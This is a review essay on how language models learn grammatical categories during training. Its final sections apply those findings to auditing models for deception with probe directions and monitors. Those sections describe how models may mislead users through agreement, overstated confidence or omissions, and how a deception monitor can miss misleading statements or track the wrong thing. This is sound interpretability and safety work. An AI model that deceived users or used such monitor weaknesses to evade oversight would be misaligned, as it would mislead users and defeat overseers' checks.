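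These results cover a much later stage of training than Desai and Nair's. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so by the study's earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000, it had trained on about 20 times as much text as the BabyLM model had at 100 million tokens.

### Classes before individual verbs

The most direct case for abstraction-first learning comes from Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*. They followed GPT-2 Small through 450 checkpoints and recorded its predictions after beginnings such as "Toby accordingly goes to the". Motion verbs like "go" call for a place in this position, while dative verbs like "give" call for a recipient. For every pair of verbs, Jian and Manning measured how much the predictions differed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and looked for the start of two kinds of learning:

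- Class learning: the predictions for a verb are significantly closer to those for its own class than to those for the other class.
- Item learning: the predictions for verbs within a class begin to differ from one another.

In one comparison, GPT-2 began learning verb classes about 50 training steps before it began learning differences between individual verbs. In a second comparison, between reciprocal verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of learning began at the same time. In a baseline that only counted the words near each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before classes. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 has a bias towards forming abstractions.

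Another test used relative clauses. "The person that they sold the land to" has a gap after "to", while "The person thinks that they sold the land to" needs a noun there. As soon as GPT-2's predictions distinguished such pairs, they did so consistently across many verbs. But this happened at a median of training step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs, so the model did not learn one rule for relative clauses and apply it to every verb at once. The preposition may explain part of the delay, since the reciprocal sentences use "with" instead of "to".

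This makes the abstraction-first result easier to reconcile with the others. GPT-2 generalised across verbs of the same class almost immediately, but the timing differed between classes, as it did between constructions in Pythia. In the BabyLM model, transfer between constructions grew along with the effects within each construction but stayed incomplete. These results are consistent with language models forming small abstractions early and taking longer to extend them.

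### Can a memoriser look abstract?

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, object that the order of class and item learning does not reveal how a model learns. They simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner keeps a separate record for every verb, so nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell". With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it estimates probabilities as follows:

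probability of a word after a verb = (times seen after that verb + k) / (all words seen after that verb + 1,000k)

The constant k controls how much each observation changes the learner's estimates. Before any observations, every word has a probability of 0.001. After one observation, a learner with k = 0.001 raises the observed word's probability to 1.001 / 2, or about 0.50, while a learner with k = 1 raises it only to 2 / 1,001, or about 0.002.

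With k at 0.1 or below, item learning appeared to come first in at least 98% of runs. With k at 1, class learning appeared to come first in 70% of runs and item learning in 17%, even though the learner had no classes. This happened because the class test requires only that some differences be consistently larger than others, so tiny differences can pass it. The item test requires the average divergence within a class to exceed 0.01, which takes longer when k is higher.

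The objection is a good one. It means that the order of learning isn't evidence against memorisation in GPT-2, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 memorises. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a neural network, because part of knowing "give" is knowing what it has in common with "sell".

An intervention could give stronger evidence of a shared category than the order of learning does. Researchers could take a checkpoint where class learning has just begun, use half of the verbs to learn a direction that separates dative from motion verbs, and apply it to the other half. If the model stored each verb separately, there would be no reason to expect the direction to work on the other half.

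### Features that broaden during training

The best evidence for a move from narrow to broad categories comes from Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe several checkpoints with one common list of features. They then estimated how much each feature helped Pythia 1B choose the right verb form, and divided that effect among three checkpoints:

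| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, but the features the model used for agreement kept changing after that.

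After 6 billion tokens of training, the multilingual model BLOOM had a feature for main verbs that was active only in English. By 341 billion tokens, languages shared more of their most influential features for number agreement, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, though overlap among these four had fallen slightly at 55 billion. Some features were shared early, including one for relative pronouns in five languages, among them Arabic, that had about the same influence at all three checkpoints.

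These results show that narrow features lose influence while broader ones gain it, but they don't show that the broad features formed from the narrow ones. The researchers also labelled the features by hand and found early ones harder to interpret, so they may have missed some early abstractions.

The results are also consistent with Jian and Manning's. A model can treat all plural nouns alike in its predictions even if it relies internally on many features for particular words, each of which raises the probability of a plural verb. Abstraction could then appear earlier in training in the model's behaviour than in its features.

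Models also learn the form and meaning of a construction at different times. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) follows "let alone" and three related constructions through the training of three models, including Pythia 12B. Accuracy on form peaked much earlier than accuracy on meaning.

### What a child's smaller input implies

Desai and Nair take 10 million tokens as roughly what a child has heard between the ages of two and five, and 100 million as the total by about age twelve. They cite evidence that children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at 18 months, but their model showed only a weak effect at 10 million tokens. They conclude that next-word prediction is not enough, and that human learners also need language-specific biases.

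*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* offers evidence for both sides. It tests transformers trained on 10 million words of text, with sentences that directly demonstrate certain rules removed. One rule is that the auxiliary at the front of a question comes from the main clause, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Another, called binding, allows "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself". The table gives the percentage correct, and guessing would score about 50%. The 100-million-word text was unfiltered.

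| Phenomenon | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 82 | 55–67 (ages 3–4) | 78–93 (ages 4–5) |
| Question formation | 56 | 52 | 38 (ages 3–4) | 80 (ages 4–5) |
| Binding | 53 | 73 | 58 (age 4) | 89 (age 6) |

The children did different tasks from the models, so only the trends are comparable. The models were above chance on all three phenomena after training on 10 million words, which weakens the argument for innate grammar. But children improved much faster on binding, and ten times as much text did not help the models with question formation.

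The researchers also built three biases into models. They trained one model first on an artificial language of nested brackets, guided another's attention with parsed sentences, and gave a third a preference for recent words that faded during training. The parsed sentences helped most on general grammar tests and also helped with binding and question formation, but not with islands. Performance on islands improved when the researchers combined the other two biases. No single bias consistently closed the gap with children.

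The size of that gap is uncertain because estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. The 50 million tokens at which Desai and Nair found strong effects could therefore fall within a five-year-old's experience, though not an 18-month-old's. Also, no log-odds score corresponds to what infants show in an experiment. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition* that even the relevant input is hard to quantify, and they developed an automatic way to detect filler-gap dependencies in speech to children.

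Even a large gap would show only that children have something these models lack. It could be innate grammar, but children also see what people are talking about and interact with them, and they may be better general learners.

Another possibility is that children learn in a helpful order. Perkins, Feldman and Lidz (2026), in *Mind the gap*, describe a statistical learner that looks for displaced objects in speech to children, and find that knowing which verbs require an object is an important guide. That knowledge is specific to language, but a child could acquire it from experience. GPT-2 followed the same order in Jian and Manning's study, distinguishing transitive from intransitive verbs within 100 training steps and learning relative clauses only around step 1,000 or later. The frequency of the constructions could also explain this order. To test whether the order itself helps, researchers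 could train a small model first on sentences without displaced phrases, then measure how many sentences with displaced phrases it needs to learn to handle them.

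## What a match or a mismatch means for auditing a model

An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users can start the way a researcher looking for grammatical number would. The auditor names the concept, collects honest and deceptive statements, and finds a direction that separates the model's representations of the two. The auditor can then monitor the model by watching for states far toward the deceptive end of that direction, or change its behaviour by pushing states toward the honest end. Both uses assume that the model has a concept of deception close to the auditor's own.

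Grammar is a good place to test this assumption. Speakers agree that "boys" is plural, and replacing it with "boy" changes the number without changing the rest of the sentence. Similar pairs are hard to build for deception. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is a lie if the speaker knows that the meeting is on Monday, a mistake if the speaker doesn't know, and neither if it is a line in a play.

### From grammar to deception

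As models improved, researchers moved from probing for linguistic properties to probing for higher-level concepts such as correctness, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). The argument that success with grammar will carry over to a concept like deception has three steps:

1. Models learn grammatical categories because these help them predict text. Understanding deception also helps, for example in predicting what a liar in a novel will say, so models should learn that too.
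2. Researchers can find a grammatical category from labelled examples, and they can label examples of deception as well.
3. Researchers can confirm that a model uses a grammatical category by changing its internal state and checking the output. They can do the same for deception.

The first step is plausible, but less so than for grammar, which almost every sentence in the training text gives evidence about. The text also contains much deception, mostly by people and fictional characters, so representing "this character is lying" would help a model predict it. The model may not use the same representation when it misleads a user itself, especially if it learned to do so in later training that rewarded answers people liked. Such transfer was only partial even between questions and clefts.

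The second step depends on knowing the correct answers. In this respect, deception is more like negative polarity than grammatical number. Linguists agree on clear licensors such as "no" but not on what all licensors have in common. Similarly, people recognise a clear lie but disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is deceptive. An auditor can get clear labels by telling a model to lie, but the direction found from those labels may represent only that the model was told to lie.

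The third step is the weakest. Changing a model's internal number information from plural to singular is easy to check, because the next word changes from "are" to "is" if it works. But if an auditor pushes a model toward honesty and it stops making false statements, it may have become honest, or it may now mislead people by leaving things out. To tell which, the auditor has to know what information the model has.

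An auditor can partly solve this problem by choosing questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, then giving it a reason to answer wrongly, such as a user who hopes for a different answer. The auditor then knows the right answer and has evidence that the model can give it. But this works only for questions simple enough for the auditor to check.

Auditors learn more from a method's failure on grammar than from its success. If the method gets number agreement wrong, even with clear labels and a one-word outcome, they have little reason to trust it on deception. Success on agreement doesn't show that the method will work on deception, which is harder to test.

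### Errors an audit can make

An audit that asks whether a model uses a concept has four possible outcomes:

| Does the model use the concept? | Test result | Grammatical example | Consequence in an audit of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | Flipping the subject's number inside BERT changed the verb form it chose. | No error. The auditor can monitor the concept and try to change it. |
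| Yes | Negative | A classifier could barely read agents from a small part of Gemma, but removing directions there made the model worse at identifying agents. | Missed concept. The auditor wrongly reports that the model has no mechanism for deception. |
| No | Positive | Raising one feature in Pythia 70M made it favour plural verbs, although that feature normally follows a noun other than the verb's subject. | False discovery. The auditor monitors something unrelated to the model's deception. |
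| No | Negative | A model that only counted five-word sequences scored exactly zero on a filler-gap test. | No error, but the auditor can't easily distinguish this from a missed concept. |

In the last example, we know the negative result is correct because a five-word window is too short for the dependencies in the test. Auditors don't have that kind of knowledge about a large model. A false discovery can also go unnoticed for a long time, because a monitor that tracks the wrong thing may raise as few alarms as a working monitor would on an honest model.

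An auditor can find a direction that tracks something real but covers only part of the intended category. A filler-gap direction learned from sentences about people worked less well on sentences about things, and a direction for English number might not separate the Arabic dual from the plural. Suppose that honest statements average 0 along a deception direction, true but misleading statements 4, and outright lies 10. A monitor with its threshold set at 5 would catch most of the lies and miss most of the misleading statements. It would look nearly perfect if the auditor tested it only on outright lies.

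The second is a mechanism that the model also uses for things other than the concept. Strengthening the three attention heads that supply filler information in Pythia 1B also improved its judgements about agreement and several other grammatical phenomena. A model's deception might similarly depend on heads that track what another person believes. The model would need the same heads to clear up a misunderstanding or write a detective story. Switching them off could damage those abilities, and a detector based on their activity would flag harmless tasks. Changing a single direction in the heads' output would be more precise, but that direction might cover only some kinds of deception.

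### Whether a mismatch counts against the model or the concept

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models can inform linguistic theory without replacing it. On this view, a mismatch may be a reason to reconsider the theory. Their example is c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's syntax tree that many linguistic rules refer to. They imagine finding a neuron whose activation is positive exactly when one word c-commands another. This would be good evidence that c-command is useful for processing English and that a model can learn it with little built-in grammar. They stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result.

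Failing to find c-command in a model would be harder to interpret than finding it. The method may have missed it, people may use it while models don't, or neither may use it. In the last case, c-command could still be a good description of which sentences people accept, but not of how people process those sentences.

In their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald follow Dennett in comparing linguistic categories to beliefs. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. Yet knowing people's beliefs helps us predict what they do. Likewise, a model might regularly mislead users without having an internal direction for deception, because it has separate habits of agreeing with them, overstating its confidence and leaving out failed attempts. An auditor who finds no common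 direction should therefore not conclude that the model is honest, but look for each habit separately.

The commentators disagree about how much models can reveal about people. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) considers three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and its physical machinery. He concludes that models are good candidates as tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. Futrell and Mahowald report that Resnik compares people and models to dolphins, which find prey by echoes, and sharks, which find prey by electric fields. They answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks.

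Others take stronger positions on both sides. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings of words can still learn hierarchical structure. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell argue that models often learn languages with unnatural structures as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald object that in a 2024 study they co-authored, every "impossible" variant was harder to learn than English. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan suggests that progress may require abandoning some long-held ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language.

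Auditors don't need to settle most of this dispute, because a direction that controls whether a model's verbs are singular or plural is useful to them whether or not people have anything like it. But the concepts auditors start with come from people. If Resnik is right that there is little reason to expect models to use human algorithms, each of those concepts is a guess about how the model works and needs its own test.

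### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, a more optimistic idea from AI safety research, holds that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same high-level concepts. Futrell and Mahowald make a related argument about language, based on what Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle in 2021. A hard problem imposes many constraints, so it has few solutions, and systems that solve it should resemble each other. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, but a visual system has to be fast and reliable and cope with changing light, so fewer designs will work. A network trained only to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and its later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in primates.

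The results on grammar only partly support convergence. In several models, a few attention heads were used for all the filler-gap constructions, but the directions were less general. The models also learned from text written by people who already follow the rules of grammar, so the resemblance may come from that text instead of from the difficulty of the problem.

A concept that a model learned from human text is as useful to an auditor as one it would have formed anyway. But the concept's origin matters for behaviour that develops in later training, where there may be no human examples to learn from. The contravariance principle also gives less reason to expect a model's concepts to match ours for deception than for grammar, because there are many ways to mislead someone.

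Children and models may also learn language in different orders. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, in a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, point out that children first learn mainly nouns for concrete objects, while models early in training mostly produce "the", full stops and commas. Both can still end up with the same abstractions, but this difference is a reason to test whether they do instead of assuming it.

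Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and they expect close inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model. OpenAI found in 2017 that its activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept. A new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, reminds them to look for differences.

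They also doubt that larger models will close the gap, because a system that surpasses people may have concepts that people lack. Their best evidence is that researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so this is weaker evidence about models trained on human text.

Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words to a model's vocabulary by freezing the model and training only each new word's vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. A random guesser has a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten tries (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma kept guessing 5 and 7, and had only about a 20% chance even after 100 tries. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

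They trained another word, meant to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When prompts asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, and 3.2 when prompts asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest.

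These experiments show that a new word can control a model and combine with ordinary words such as "not". They don't show that existing vocabulary is inadequate, because diversity and quality are already human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words might serve the same purpose, but consider it too cumbersome. The grammatical results support their advice about labels, because calling something a "filler direction" makes it easy to overlook how unevenly it works.

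### Fitting a symbolic description to a model

Auditors may also need to know how a model combines concepts. "The user deceived the assistant" and "The assistant deceived the user" contain the same words, but only the second is a reason for concern. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test whether models represent sentences like these as words paired with roles, such as subject and object.

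Their method, DISCOVER, gives each word and each role a vector. It multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for the whole sentence. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two possible sentences become:

- cats chase dogs: (1, 2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 1) = (1, 2, 3, 1)
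- dogs chase cats: (3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 2) = (3, 1, 1, 2)

Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both. The method then applies a linear transformation to match the size and orientation of the model's representations. Training adjusts this transformation and the vectors until the result is as close as possible to those representations.

The main test used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The researchers replaced its representations of the input, at every layer, with these approximations and let it answer as usual. With the best set of roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They also edited sentences inside the model. When they changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types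 of edit, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time on average.

The researchers supplied the roles, so the method did not discover them, but it can reject a proposed set, as it did in several cases. For example, roles based on a word's position from each end of the sentence approximated seven language models' representations of the full stop after complex sentences much better than syntactic roles did. In GPT-OSS's six tasks, roles designed for each task worked best. For two of the grammar tasks, edits that respected sentence structure succeeded, while edits that respected only word order mostly failed.

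A good fit does not show that the model uses exactly the proposed roles. If a model tracks only a word's position from the left, roles that combine its positions from the left and right will fit just as well, because they include the position from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to test whether networks use this general kind of structure. An earlier version of the method could form its own roles, but they chose not to use it here.

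There is better evidence that the models combine words and roles systematically. The researchers left certain combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject, out of the method's training data and then tested the method on them. If a model stored each combination separately, the method could only guess where the unfamiliar words belonged. Three such words can be arranged in six ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. The method did clearly better than guessing in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic.

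McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the final full stop. At the middle layer, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real representations and 96% from symbolic approximations of them. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS follows the symbolic structure only approximately. An auditor who studied only the approximations would therefore overestimate how closely the model follows that structure.

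### Checks an auditor can take over

The first check is to test on held-out cases. Geiger and colleagues point out that we often want to predict how a system will behave after further training as well as in new settings. An auditor who learns a direction from false statements about geography should check that it also works on false statements about the model's own actions and on misleading omissions. The auditor should choose these cases before seeing any scores, and vary the topic, wording and type of deception separately to find out which causes a failure. The auditor should also repeat the tests after further training, since the features Pythia used for agreement kept changing after its accuracy was already high.

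Unrelated controls are just as important. A deception monitor should not flag a model that makes an honest mistake, writes dialogue for a villain or reports someone else's lie. Honest mistakes are the most useful of these controls because they test whether the monitor detects deception or only falsehood. The auditor should also run the random-label control by training a direction on the same statements with arbitrary labels.

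The third check is to confirm the result in the model's components. If a direction appears to control deception, the auditor can use activation patching between honest and deceptive runs to find which components matter. If the same few components matter for several kinds of deception, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. The auditor should then measure what else changes when those components are weakened or strengthened, including the model's ability to describe other people's beliefs.

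The auditor should also search for structure that nobody has named. They can start by removing the deception direction and checking whether the model still misleads people. If it does, they can use sparse autoencoders, or a method that splits up the model's weights, to look for other differences between honest and deceptive runs. They should give anything they find a neutral label until it has predicted the model's behaviour in new cases and intervening on it has changed that behaviour. They should also run the same tests on arbitrary divisions of the same examples, to see how easily a meaningless division can pass.
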